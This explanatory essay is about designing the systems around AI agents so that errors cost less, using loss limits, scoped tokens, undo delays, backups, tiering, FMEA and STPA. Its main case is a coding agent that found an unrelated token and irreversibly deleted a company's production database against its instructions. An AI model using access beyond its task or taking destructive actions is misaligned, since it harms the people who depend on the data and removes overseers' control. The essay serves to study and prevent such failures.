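# Risk-aware architecture for AI systems: limiting the cost of errors by design

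## What limiting the cost of errors by design means

Risk-aware architecture is the practice of designing the whole system around an AI model to limit the damage from the model's errors. Because every model is sometimes wrong, the designers decide in advance how much damage one error may do. They then build the surrounding software, permissions and procedures so that a person or program notices the error, a person can stop it, and the damage stays within that limit. Without this planning, companies learn from accidents how much damage an error can do, as several have since giving AI systems access to their live data.

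One of them is PocketOS, a small company whose software handles reservations and payments for car rental businesses. On 24 April 2026, the date given in the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* entry, a coding agent deleted its production database. (An agent is an AI system that chooses and carries out a series of actions through software tools. This one was Cursor, a programming tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6.) The company's founder, Jer Crane, described what happened a day later in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system where developers try things out before changing the live, or production, one. It hit a credential mismatch and decided to fix it by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway. It needed an access token, a string that works like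 a password for programs. It found one in a file unrelated to the task and sent Railway a single delete command. The volume held the production data, and the whole thing took nine seconds.

The newest backup Crane could find was three months old. The next morning, a Saturday, people came to collect cars from rental businesses that no longer had their bookings, and Crane spent the day piecing reservations together from payment records, calendars and emails.

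Three separate design faults turned one bad command into that Saturday:

- The token had far more authority than its job needed. Crane had created it to add and remove web domains. It also worked for every other command in Railway's API, the interface through which programs give Railway instructions, and deletion was one of them.
- The API deleted immediately. Anyone who deleted a volume in Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to undo it. An earlier post by Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab, *How We Oops-Proofed Infrastructure Deletion on Railway*, prints the code behind that undo: the function deletes at once unless the request asks for a delay. Dashboard deletions went through the delayed path and this API call did not.
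- The same call hit the backups. Railway's *Backups* page lists it among the known limitations: "Wiping a volume deletes all backups."

Fixing any one of the three problems would probably have reduced the incident to a nuisance. If the token had worked only for domains, the request would have been refused. With a delay, Crane could have undone it, and with backups stored elsewhere, he could have restored the data himself.

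Railway had also seen this fault before, in reports on its support forum. On 13 April a customer, antjanlaban (2026), in *Postgress volume lost*, reported deleting the wrong production volume through the same API call while sorting out two volumes attached to one database. A Railway employee answered that the deletion was immediate and permanent, and that the 48-hour delay applied only to deletions made in the dashboard. Another customer, davidmreed, in *Volume deleted via bad Terraform apply*, had lost a volume around February when an infrastructure tool misfired, and Railway could not recover that one either. Neither post mentions an AI agent. Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026), dated 1 May, announces the 48-hour delay for API deletions, which the company says it shipped after seeing an agent delete a production database.

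### Where the two accounts differ

Crane and Railway agree on the command and on what it did. They disagree about why it could do so much.

Crane wrote that Railway offered no way to restrict tokens by operation, environment or resource, so every token in effect had full control. In Railway's reply, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab lists narrower tokens, limited to a single workspace or project, and says PocketOS's token was the broadest kind. Abdelwahab also concedes that the token page did not make the choice obvious and that the easiest route through it gave too much access. Each side seems partly right. According to Abdelwahab's list, a customer could limit a token to one workspace or project, but only the sign-in route for third-party apps came with permissions for particular actions. The list does not include a token that could only change domains,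 which is what Crane needed.

Crane said the backups vanished because Railway keeps them in the same volume as the data. Abdelwahab said the deletion cascaded in a way that made them look unavailable, and that Railway also holds offsite "disaster backups" for every customer. In a statement to ABC News, Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, blamed a "rogue customer AI" that called a legacy endpoint with a fully permissioned token (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*). "Legacy" is an odd description, because the call was in Railway's public documentation and the employee who answered the customer on 13 April quoted from that page.

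Railway did recover the data. Crane had waited more than 30 hours for an answer when he wrote his post. Both men say the restoration took 30 minutes once Cooper stepped in. Most of the outage was therefore spent waiting, and PocketOS could not shorten that wait on its own.

Abdelwahab wrote that the issue "can't happen moving forward", which looks right for this exact call. But in May, a customer who had replaced a production volume learned that the 48-hour window covers deleted volumes and that a wiped volume has "no path forward" (muckenhammer-create, 2026, *Production Data Loss*). In September, in the thread *Volume data loss*, Railway's support bot told a customer with emptied tables that Railway had no automatic snapshots to restore them from. PocketOS got its data back through a recovery that other customers could not count on.

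### The basic terms

An *error* is a wrong output or action by the AI component, whatever its cause. Here it was the delete command. The definition covers any cause because the cause is often unclear, and a designer doesn't need to know it to contain the error. When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it generated a text saying that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. Aquino (2026), in *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business*, adds that the volume had the same name in staging and production, which would make the guess easier to understand. But an explanation that an agent generates after the fact is weak evidence about what happened inside the model.

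A *failure mode* is a particular way a component or the whole system can go wrong. For example, one failure mode of an agent is deleting a volume in the wrong environment, and one failure mode of the system around it is that the host carries out a deletion nobody can reverse.

A *hazard* is a state of the system that leads to a loss if conditions are unfavourable, and a *loss* is the harm that results from an error, such as lost money, injury, destroyed data or a wrongly denied right. The hazard at PocketOS was a token that gave control over production data, stored in a file the agent could read. It existed before the agent did anything wrong, and would have remained harmless and unnoticed if the agent had never looked in the file. The loss was the missing bookings and a disrupted Saturday for everyone affected. For a day and a half, three months of data also appeared to be lost.

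*Reach* is everything a single error can affect; engineers often call it "blast radius". At PocketOS, the agent's task concerned staging, but its reach was everything the token gave it access to. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) states the rule as "Authority, not instruction, defines blast radius." By Crane's account, both Cursor's built-in rules and the project's own told the agent not to run destructive commands unless someone asked for them. *From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim* (2026), which analyses the case for insurers, notes that such rules reportedly existed but that no technical control enforced the boundary around production, either at the token or at the backups.

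A *safeguard* is any design feature that prevents, reveals, limits, stops or undoes an error. The 48-hour delay and a backup in another building are both safeguards. An *override* is a way for a person to refuse, stop, change or reverse what the system does. Crane had no working override. He told Aquino that he was at his computer during those nine seconds and realized something was wrong when texts began to arrive about systems going down. He had received no request for approval, and he had no way to undo what the system had done.

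### Fewer errors and cheaper errors

There are two ways to lose less. One is to make the model err less often, with a better model, better training or clearer instructions. The other is to make each error cost less, which is a matter of the system around the model. If an agent takes *N* actions a day, errs with probability *p* on each, and an error costs *c* on average, the expected daily loss is

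*N* × *p* × *c*.

Work on the model lowers *p*, while most work on architecture lowers *c*. A safeguard that blocks a wrong action before it takes effect can be counted as lowering either one.

Lowering *p* is worth doing, and it is happening. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt 96 reported agent incidents as 108 offline tests and ran current models through them. Five models repeated the reported harm in 18% to 33% of runs. A newer model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, did so in 12% of runs on the 63 tests it completed, compared with 15% to 35% for the other five on the same tests. Only older or weaker models repeated some of the reported mistakes. Still, 12% is a lot if the harm is a deleted database, even allowing that these tests deliberately put the agent in situations where others had failed. Crane defended his own setup by saying he had bought the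 best model on sale.

*When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu, 2026) shows the effect of *c* most clearly. The researchers gave the same tasks to the same four small models on nine database systems, then tried to repair the damage. On Apache Cassandra with default settings, the agents destroyed protected records in 62 of 432 trials, but none of the loss was permanent because Cassandra by default takes a snapshot before it empties or drops a table. On MySQL, the agents destroyed records about as often (66 of 432 trials), and all of the loss was permanent.

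Three features of the study make Cassandra look better by comparison. The repair ran seconds after the mistake. More than half of the permanent losses across all the systems were of a backup table whose originals survived. The MySQL setup cleared the change log, from which an operator might have rebuilt some of the data. Still, the gap between the two systems comes from what happens after the error.

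Kaya and colleagues also ran a library of scripted mistakes, with no model involved, on four database systems. Without preparation, 68 of the 80 runs ended in permanent loss of protected records. With the vendors' minimum backup in place, none did. They treat this as a check that the backup recipes work, since nobody had written new data between the backup and the mistake, and a real company would lose whatever had come in since its last copy. In the PocketOS accident and the two earlier ones they describe, at SaaStr and DataTalks.Club, an agent deleted production data against or beyond its instructions, and a layer the agent could not reach likewise saved the data.

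A designer can also promise more about a limit on what the token can do than about an error rate. The limit holds whatever the model does, provided that it works and the model has no access to a second token. An error rate is an estimate from past behaviour, and it can shift with a new model version or an unusual request.

### Which safeguard to try first

Safety engineers do not treat all safeguards as equal. ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, sets an order of preference, which BSI's *Risk control in the third edition of ISO 14971* explains with examples:

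1. Remove the hazard through inherently safe design. A manufacturer can shape a single-use device so that nobody can use it twice, or enclose live electrical parts so that nobody can touch them.
2. If that is not possible, add protective measures, which make harm less likely, less severe or both. Barriers around moving parts belong here, and so do alarms.
3. If the risk is still too high, give users information: warnings, instructions, training.

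According to the Johner Institute's *risk minimization* article, both laws and standards require manufacturers to remove hazards where they can, then add barriers, and only then rely on warnings. The same reasoning applies to software. Once a hazard is removed, nothing else has to work to prevent the harm, whereas a barrier has to work when it is needed, and a warning has to reach someone who reads it, believes it and acts on it in time. If that reader is an AI agent, the designer is relying on the same component whose errors are the problem.

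Before 24 April, Railway's API relied on the last measure on this list. Railway's *Manage Volumes with the Public API* included one sentence warning that the call permanently deletes the volume and all its data. Railway later added a delay, which is a protective measure. Removing the hazard would have required a token that could not delete volumes, but Railway promised only to review how customers choose a token's scope.

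Wang and colleagues' experiments give some support for starting at the top. They paired each rebuilt incident with a control, the same task with only the blamed hazard removed. In one incident, modelled on the SaaStr deletion, the agent has to fix a bug in a project whose test suite wipes and rebuilds a table in the production database. Current models wiped the production records in about half of the runs. When the test suite used a temporary database instead, the records survived in all 15 runs. Across all the experiments, removing the hazard reduced the share of runs that caused harm from between 18% and 33% to at most 1%.

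That drop is partly built in. Before running any model, the researchers checked each control with a deliberately reckless script and looked for runs that ended without harm, so a figure near zero was expected. The more useful finding may be how ordinary the hazards were. Of 72 incidents that had done real-world harm, 62 involved no attacker. The agent was doing its task and missed something like a shared database or an amount in the wrong unit. A designer can often remove such hazards while keeping the task.

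The same tests also provide the best evidence for warnings. When a note after each tool output named the hazard and its consequence, harm fell for all five models, to 2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. When a note of equal length left the hazard out, harm stayed between 83% and 98%. So a specific warning can work very well on a model. But someone has to know the hazard to write the warning, and a team that knows its tests wipe the production database can run them on a different database instead.

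The order is a preference, and removing a hazard often means giving up something useful. For example, an agent with no access to production cannot repair it. Under BSI's explanation, manufacturers choose their measures and then estimate the risk that remains. If they cannot practicably reduce it further, they may weigh it against the device's benefits. They must also check that the new measures have not created new risks. Railway's delay created a small problem of this kind. In August, the customer meirelon kept repeating deletions that had already worked (*Detached volumes can't be deleted*), because the success message did not mention the 48-hour delay and the volumes were still listed.

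### A refund agent

Databases are an awkward place to do sums, because it is hard to put a price on a deleted table. Refunds are easier. Take an invented online retailer that hands its refund requests to an agent. The agent reads each request, looks up the order, and either pays or declines. It handles 10,000 requests a day, spread evenly around the clock. In 6,000 of them the customer has a right to a refund, which averages $50, and the other 4,000 do not qualify. An agent that made no errors would therefore pay out

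6,000 × $50 = $300,000 a day, or $12,500 an hour.

The agent may pay someone it should have declined, decline someone it should have paid, or pay the wrong amount. Suppose it gets 1 request in 100 wrong and each error costs $50. With 10,000 requests a day, the expected loss is 10,000 × 0.01 × $50 = $5,000 a day. A model that errs half as often would save the retailer $2,500 a day, and so would a design that halves the cost of each error.

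But the average hides the cases that matter most. If the agent misplaces a decimal point and refunds $50,000 on a $500 order, that one payment equals ten days of ordinary errors. A better model makes this rarer, but a payment system that refuses anything above $500 prevents it, however the agent arrived at the figure.

Small errors can also occur in large numbers. A systematic error repeats in every similar case because of a single cause, such as a misread returns policy or a faulty price table. Each payment may look normal on its own. If such an error made the agent pay every valid refund twice, the retailer would lose another $12,500 every hour until someone noticed.

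## Deciding how much an error may cost

A retailer that pays every valid refund twice loses an extra $12,500 an hour. How serious that is depends on how long it continues and how much the retailer can afford to lose. Before choosing any safeguards, the designers therefore need to set a *loss limit*, the largest loss from one incident that they are willing to allow. To set it, they need to know what can be lost and who would lose it.

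### Listing the losses

A list of losses can start from the company's own accounts, but it should also record who bears each loss, because the accounts can hide losses to customers. If the refund agent wrongly declines 60 valid claims a day, the accounts improve, because the retailer keeps $3,000 a day that belongs to its customers.

Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, a proposed method for deciding whether to deploy an AI system, uses a register with twelve categories of harm. They include money, privacy, physical safety, discrimination and loss of dignity. For each entry the team records who suffers the harm, how severe it is, how far it spreads, how long it lasts and whether anyone can reverse it. The team also writes down how much of the harm it will tolerate, or that it will tolerate none. A short version for the refund agent might look like this:

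| Loss | Who bears it | Can the retailer price it? |
|---|---|---|
| Refund paid on an invalid claim | Retailer | Yes: the payment, less whatever it gets back |
| Valid claim declined | Customer | The refund, yes; the denied right, no |
| One customer's order details sent to another | Customer | No, and nobody can take the details back |
| One group of customers declined more often than others | Those customers | No |

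Srivastava does not convert the unpriced harms into money to add them up. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), Federal Reserve economists writing in their own names, take the same view in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*. They argue that no defensible exchange rate converts an exposed customer record into dollars. Picking a rate anyway hides a value judgement inside a constant. They also point out that a financial reserve only helps against losses that money can repair. A bank can hold capital against bad loans, but no reserve makes a leaked customer list secret again. They conclude that only prevention works against irreversible harm. That conclusion assumes that human review cannot intercept the irreversible action, but a person who must approve the action beforehand sometimes can.

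Srivastava acknowledges that refusing to price some harms leaves no single total for comparing two designs. In practice, the retailer would need several limits. It might cap the dollar amount of wrong payments and the number of customers wrongly declined, and ban outright showing anyone another customer's order.

Insurance can shift part of a loss from the company to an insurer. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026), which works out how to insure agents, converts an expected loss into a claimable one by applying a deductible, a policy limit and a discount for attribution. The company bears the rest. Srivastava's method records insurance as a transfer of risk and gives it no credit for reducing harm. This seems right, because an insurance payment would not have restored the missing bookings for PocketOS's customers that Saturday.

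### Average losses and worst cases

The refund agent makes scattered mistakes on 1% of requests, which cost the retailer $5,000 a day. The retailer can budget for this loss, as shops do for theft.

Suppose the agent misreads a rule about return deadlines and pays 2,000 of the 4,000 unjustified claims it receives each day. At $50 per claim, the mistake costs $100,000 if someone finds it within a day and $3 million if nobody finds it for 30 days.

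Averages make these two problems look alike. If the misread rule happens once every two years and lasts 30 days each time, it costs about $4,100 a day on average, which is less than the scattered errors cost. But the retailer loses the full $3 million in one month, which a small retailer may not survive.

Srivastava therefore keeps three figures apart:

- *Expected loss* is the average.
- *Stressed loss* is the loss in one stated scenario that is severe but plausible. It needs no probability, only a list of assumptions.
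- *Tail loss* describes the worst few outcomes, for example the average of the worst 1%. Srivastava allows it only where the data support a whole distribution of losses.

A newly deployed agent rarely has that much data, so the stressed loss, which is $3 million for the retailer, is usually the figure to design around.

Multiplying separate averages can also underestimate the expected loss. Nagaraj and Lee describe an attack that simultaneously makes an agent more likely to do harm, suppresses the logs that would reveal it, and widens the agent's access. In their simulation, the true expected loss was 2.1 times the product of the separate averages, and the 99.9th percentile loss was 210 times the expected loss. They chose the inputs for illustration, so the multiples mean little for any real system, but the product should still underestimate the expected loss wherever one cause drives several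 factors.

### From a loss limit to a deadline

For an error that repeats, a simple formula is enough to begin with:

loss per incident = wrong actions per hour × cost of each × hours until stopped.

The misread rule produces 2,000 wrong payments a day, or about 83 an hour. At $50 each, the retailer loses about $4,170 an hour. If it sets its loss limit at $50,000, it has

$50,000 ÷ $4,170 per hour ≈ 12 hours

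to find the error and stop it. Detection time is only part of this. If the team needs an hour to halt payments after noticing the problem, it has to notice within 11.

That rules out some ways of running the system. If a team checks the refund figures every weekday at 9 a.m., an error that begins just after Friday's check runs for 72 hours and costs $300,000, six times the limit. Paying every valid refund twice reaches the $50,000 limit in four hours. The misplaced decimal point uses up nearly all of the limit in a single payment, so no monitoring is fast enough to catch it in time.

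Someone with authority over the money has to choose the $50,000 limit, since the formula doesn't supply it. That person should consider how much the retailer could pay without serious trouble and how often it expects such incidents. Six incidents a year at the full limit would cost $300,000. If the team can't meet the resulting deadline, it can cap the amount paid per day, or management can raise the limit and knowingly accept a larger possible loss.

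The formula assumes that the rate and the cost stay constant, but they may not. For example, once word gets around that a shop refunds everything, more people will ask for refunds. The formula also counts only the direct loss, and a large enough direct loss can cause further losses.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012 the American broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because of a fault in its order-routing software. The router was conventional software with no language model, but the case shows how quickly an automated system can exceed a written limit that the software doesn't enforce. The fullest account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order that settled the US Securities and Exchange Commission's case against the firm. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

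The router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market. It still contained an old function, Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 engineers moved the counter that stopped Power Peg once an order was filled, without retesting Power Peg afterwards. In July 2012 Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme. The new code reused a flag that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician did not copy the new code to one of the eight servers, and Knight had no procedure requiring a second person to check.

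When the market opened, seven servers worked correctly. On the eighth, the flag started Power Peg, which kept sending orders because it received no signal that they had been filled. In about 45 minutes, it turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades. Knight ended up holding $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and owed another $3.15 billion of shares it had sold without owning.

The loss averaged about $10 million a minute over the 45 minutes. At that rate, someone would have had to stop the router within five minutes to stay within a $50 million loss limit.

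Knight had time to act before the market opened at 9:30. From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 emails naming the router and an error, "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived.

Knight also had a maximum position of $2 million for the account where the unwanted shares piled up, but had not connected that limit to anything that could stop orders. If the position had grown at an even pace, it would have passed the limit in less than a second. Someone had to watch the monitoring screen, which didn't display the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy. Senior staff saw the position growing at the open, but they had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect the router, so engineers looked for the fault while the router kept trading. One attempted fix was to remove the new code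 from the seven healthy servers, which set off Power Peg there too.

Ten months earlier, Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million when a trading desk kept using test data after the market opened. According to the SEC, the firm fixed that problem but did not ask more broadly whether it could stop erroneous orders. Daniel Hawke, who led the SEC's market abuse unit, told brokers to look at each component and ask "what would happen if the component malfunctions" (SEC, 2013). One way to answer that question with a number is to estimate a stressed loss.

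Knight Capital put the pre-tax loss and related costs at $461.1 million in its third-quarter results, far more than the $12 million penalty. In its notice about an emergency sale of $400 million in shares, the company said the loss had set off a crisis of confidence and liquidity that threatened its ability to continue operating. The SEC found that in 37 stocks the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half the trading, and some other investors got worse prices as a result.

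### Separating failure from harm

The loss formula starts once something has gone wrong. To compare safeguards, a designer also wants to know how likely that is, and how often a failure actually does harm. Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, split the expected loss per decision into three factors:

expected loss = *P*(*F*) × *P*(*H* | *F*, *A*) × *E*[*S* | *H*].

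*P*(*F*) is the chance that the system fails. *P*(*H* | *F*, *A*) is the chance that a failure causes harm, given the level of automation *A*, which runs from 0 to 1. *E*[*S* | *H*] is the average severity of the harm. A better model lowers the first factor, while approval steps, monitoring and stop buttons lower the second.

In one worked example, a lender handles 1,000 credit applications a month. The system fails on 3% of them, and each failure that takes effect costs $50,000. With almost no human review, 85% of failures take effect, and the lender loses 1,000 × 0.03 × 0.85 × $50,000 = $1,275,000 a month. If people review the larger approvals and only 15% of failures take effect, the loss falls to $225,000. Review that costs $100,000 a month would then save more than ten times its cost. All of these inputs are invented, including the effect of the reviewers, so the example shows how to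 do the calculation but gives no evidence that review works this well.

The split is useful because it makes a team state which factor a safeguard is meant to change, but several of the assumptions behind it are questionable.

One theorem in the paper treats harm as certain once a wrong action has been executed. That leaves no place for undo. It would give Cassandra and MySQL about the same chance of harm in the experiments by Kaya and colleagues, although only the losses on MySQL were permanent. A designer could still count recovery as lower severity, and Nagaraj and Lee do this explicitly. They multiply the size of the harm by (1 − ψ), where

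ψ = chance of detecting the error in time × chance of repairing it once detected.

If the retailer catches 60% of wrong payments in time and recovers half of those, ψ is 0.3 and the average cost of a mistake falls from $50 to $35. This extends the deadline from 12 hours to about 17.

Srivastava and Sah also assume that harm requires a failure. But an agent that correctly applies an unfair returns policy harms customers without any error, and a person may cause harm by misusing a working system. *R-BED*, a later paper by Srivastava, adds separate terms for these two cases and drops the assumption that the chance of failure is independent of how the system is deployed. That dependence matters a great deal for an agent, because each extra step is another chance to go wrong. If each step has a 0.1% chance of a harmful action, a 100-step task has a 9.5% chance of at least one.

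The weakest part is the application to Knight Capital. Srivastava and Sah write

$440 million ≈ *P*(*F*) × 0.9 × $500 million

and conclude that the chance of failure was about 0.98 for each deployment. But the left-hand side is one loss that happened, and the right-hand side is an average over everything that might have happened. A house that burns to the ground does not show that it had a 98% chance of catching fire. The sum isn't even stable: with the SEC's figure of $460 million, it gives a probability of 102%. It also puts the automation level, 0.9, where the chance of harm should be, although the lending example pairs that same level with 0.85.

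Their estimates that better oversight would have cut Knight's loss by 83%, and better testing by 90%, start from the same 0.98, so they are weak evidence. The SEC's findings are enough to justify better oversight and testing. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* uses Knight's loss more carefully, to indicate how large a trading loss can get rather than how often such losses happen.

### Sorting tasks into tiers

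A company with hundreds of possible uses for agents can't do this arithmetic for each one. Most such companies sort the uses into tiers and give each tier its own rules. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), lists factors to consider under two headings.

The impact of an error is greater when:

- the field tolerates few mistakes, or important business processes depend on the agent;
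- the agent can see sensitive data or reach outside systems;
- it can change data as well as read it, or has a wide range of tools;
- people can't easily reverse its actions.

An error is more likely when:

- the agent chooses its own steps instead of following a set procedure;
- the task is complex;
- the agent takes in material from outside, which may carry hidden instructions;
- an outside company runs the agent and the user can see little of how it works;
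- several agents interact.

The refund agent pays out money, sees customer data and reads text written by strangers, but it follows a written procedure and has few tools.

One of the framework's examples is Dayos, an automation company that replaced its own system for internal IT requests with an agent. Before launch it scored each type of request, or ticket, on three questions. How bad is it if the agent gets this wrong? Can someone undo the action? Is it realistic for a person to review each step? The answers produced three tiers:

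| Tier | Share of tickets | Examples | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | Password resets, access requests | Resolve the ticket once the user confirms; a reviewer audits a sample biweekly |
| 2 | 30% | Failed connections between systems, changes to the chart of accounts | Diagnose and propose a fix; an engineer must approve it |
| 3 | 10% | Production deployments, security changes, permission changes | Nothing |

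The third question is useful because requiring a person to review every step is worthless if nobody has time to do it. Some of the placements look doubtful, though. Dayos treats tier 1 as fully reversible, but if the agent grants access to the wrong person, revoking it later does not undo what that person has read. The framework gives no error rates for any tier, so it is hard to tell how well the sorting has worked.

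The questions also leave out how often the same mistake could repeat before someone notices. A single $50 refund would land in the lowest tier on any sensible scale. But if a system misread the refund rule and issued 2,000 of them a day, the error could cost $1.4 million before an audit held every two weeks caught it. A tier system should therefore score the most damage a mistake could plausibly do through repetition, as well as the damage from a single action.

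Putting a task in Tier 3 means not automating it for now, though Dayos says it will reconsider as safeguards improve. The framework treats this as a normal outcome, because some uses don't suit agents and an ordinary program with fixed rules may serve them better. A company can also automate part of a job. At the Singapore bank OCBC, agents read clients' financial documents and draft a memo on where their wealth came from, but staff make every decision. The drug company MSD sorts agents into five levels of agency and is building automatic enforcement of its policies before it permits the higher levels.

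The retailer could let the agent approve refunds but never decline them. That would prevent most wrongful refusals, the loss that doesn't appear in its accounts. It would also send at least 4,000 requests a day to staff. At three minutes each, that is 200 hours of work a day, or 25 people on eight-hour shifts. Those people would also make mistakes.

### Are the scores just guesses?

One objection is that severity scores are opinions presented as measurements, and a good deal of evidence supports it. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a survey of the ways agents fail, describes its own severity ratings as illustrative judgements, not validated scores. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, the experts' views on severity differed most over how much probability to give to catastrophic outcomes, which are the outcomes where a loss limit matters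 most.

Experts' risk rankings also match reported incidents poorly. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) compared an expert ranking of security risks with a collection of reported incidents. Agreement was 0.20, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, a result that could be due to chance. The experts ranked prompt injection, in which hidden instructions hijack a model, first, but it came twelfth in the incident data. However, the incident data could be used to rank only 17 of the 20 risks, and most of those ranks were very uncertain.

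A detailed scoring guide helps people agree. In *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a security analysis of a protocol for payments by agents, eight people scored the same threats using one set of questions. Their scores fell in the same severity band as the original rater's in 111 of 120 cases. But people who agree can all be wrong, especially when they follow the same guide.

I think the objection is strongest against abstract scores such as "severity 4 out of 5", and weaker against the loss formula.

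The retailer can measure its requests per hour, its average refund and the time its team takes to stop payments. The loss limit is a choice about how much to accept, so it can be unwise but not inaccurate. The remaining guesswork is mostly about which mistake occurs and how many requests it affects. The retailer can test how much these guesses matter by changing them. If the misread rule affected all 4,000 unjustified claims instead of 2,000, the deadline would shrink from 12 hours to six, and a team that can barely stop payments within 12 hours should plan for that.

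## Finding the ways the system can fail before building it

The retailer can use the loss formula to set a deadline for any mistake already identified. Engineers also have methods for finding mistakes nobody has thought of yet, which they can use during design, while changes are cheap. Two of them suit the refund agent. Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) examines the parts one at a time, and System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) works backwards from the losses.

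### Going through the parts

*From nuclear safety to LLM security* (2025) describes FMEA as a bottom-up analysis in which the team lists how each component can fail and predicts the effect. The team first needs a list of components. Nowaczyk (2025), in *Architectures for Building Agentic AI*, divides an agent into components such as a planner, which proposes steps; a tool router, which turns a step into a specific tool call; and an execution gateway, which checks the call before it runs. To identify how each might fail, a team could use *Failure Modes in LLM Systems* (2025), which sorts 15 failure modes into reasoning failures, input and context failures, and system and operational failures.

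The team then scores each failure mode from 1 to 10 on severity (S), occurrence (O) and detectability (D). A high detectability score means that the failure is hard to notice. Multiplying the three gives a *risk priority number*, and the team deals with the highest numbers first. Part of the table for the refund agent might look like this:

| Part | Failure mode | S | O | D | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
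| Returns policy | The agent receives an outdated version | 8 | 3 | 7 | 168 |
| Order database | A record omits an earlier refund | 5 | 4 | 6 | 120 |
| Email service | The customer gets the same confirmation twice | 3 | 4 | 4 | 48 |
| Model | It misplaces a decimal point and refunds $50,000 | 9 | 2 | 2 | 36 |

The $50,000 payment ranks last, below a duplicate email. The scores are only positions on a scale, so a severity of 9 is not three times as bad as a severity of 3. Here it is thousands of times as bad. If the decimal error happens once every two years and a duplicate email leads to one $5 customer service call a day, the decimal error costs an average of $25,000 a year and the emails cost $1,825. The decimal error's low detectability score makes the ranking worse by lowering the product, even though the money is gone by the time anyone notices.

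Real analyses can also rank more severe failures below less severe ones. *Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (Nair, Court and colleagues, 2026) examined an AI system that plans radiotherapy, and treated a failure mode as high risk if its ratings multiplied to more than 125. Three of the ten top-ranked failure modes scored 9 for severity, including one in which the wrong person can approve a prescription, but all three fell below 125. The three failure modes above 125 scored 8, 8 and 6 for severity.

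A simple fix is to require a safeguard for every failure above a chosen severity, whatever its product, and use the product only to rank the rest. If the team has real rates and costs, it should use those instead.

*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) goes further and argues that FMEA is unsuitable for AI systems. FMEA came from hardware engineering, where parts fail at random and engineers can measure how often. Software failures are systematic, so a problem like an outdated returns policy has no comparable failure rate. This is a good reason to distrust the occurrence score, but the team still learns something by asking what happens if the policy is out of date.

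### Starting from the losses

STPA grew out of the safety researcher Nancy Leveson's work on accidents. As Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, explain, its premise is that most accidents in complex, software-heavy systems begin with unsafe interactions between parts that each work as designed. Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025), in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, set out four steps:

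1. List the losses and the hazards that could lead to them, and turn each hazard into a constraint the system must satisfy.
2. Draw who or what controls each part of the system, and what information comes back.
3. Take each control action and ask when it would be unsafe.
4. Work out why that might happen.

The retailer already has a list of losses, and its control drawing might have four levels. Finance sets spending caps and sees daily totals. The refund team can pause the agent and learns about problems from complaints. The agent can look up an order, issue or decline a refund, write to the customer, or pass the case to staff. The payment service moves the money and sends back a confirmation.

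The drawing already shows a weakness. The team that can pause the agent is the last to hear about overpayments, because customers who receive too much money rarely complain.

Step 3 uses a fixed set of questions. For "issue refund", the answers might be:

| What if the action is... | Unsafe case | Who loses |
|---|---|---|
| missing? | A customer with a valid claim gets neither money nor a reply | Customer |
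| given wrongly? | The refund exceeds what the customer paid | Retailer |
| mistimed? | The refund goes out before the item comes back | Retailer |
| stopped too soon, or applied too long? | The agent refunds one item out of three, or keeps resending a payment that has already gone through | Customer or retailer |

Step 4 is to identify possible causes. For example, the retailer could pay every valid refund twice because confirmations are slow, the software around the model reports each delay as a failure, and the agent then resends the payment.

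The team can now write design requirements. Two of the rows lead to these:

- **Mistimed:** the payment service refuses a refund for a returned item until the warehouse has recorded its arrival.
- **Applied too long:** the order system gives each approved refund one reference number, and the payment service pays each number only once.

The order system has to create the number, because an agent that made up a new one for each attempt would defeat the check. Ordinary software can enforce both requirements without judging the model's reasoning, and a tester can try to break them.

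Some published constraints are much harder to test. *Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems* applies STPA to doctors who use software to help read medical images. One hazard it lists is that the clinician relies too heavily on the system, and the matching constraint is that the clinician must not do so. This constraint only restates the hazard, so the designer still has to find a way to change the clinician's behaviour.

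It also helps to record where each requirement came from. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) links every requirement to a hazard and a loss. If someone later wants to drop the warehouse check because it slows refunds, they can see what it was meant to prevent.

### What each method misses

Suppose the order system marks an item "returned" when the customer prints a shipping label, because the warehouse uses that status to plan its work. The agent issues a refund when it sees "returned". Both follow their specifications, but the retailer ends up refunding goods that never arrive. A team checking each part separately would find no fault, but it would find the problem by asking whether the agent could issue a refund at the wrong time.

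PocketOS had a similar problem. The access token, the delete command and the backup storage all worked as Railway had built them. Asking what happens if someone deletes the wrong volume would at least have raised the question of how to get it back.

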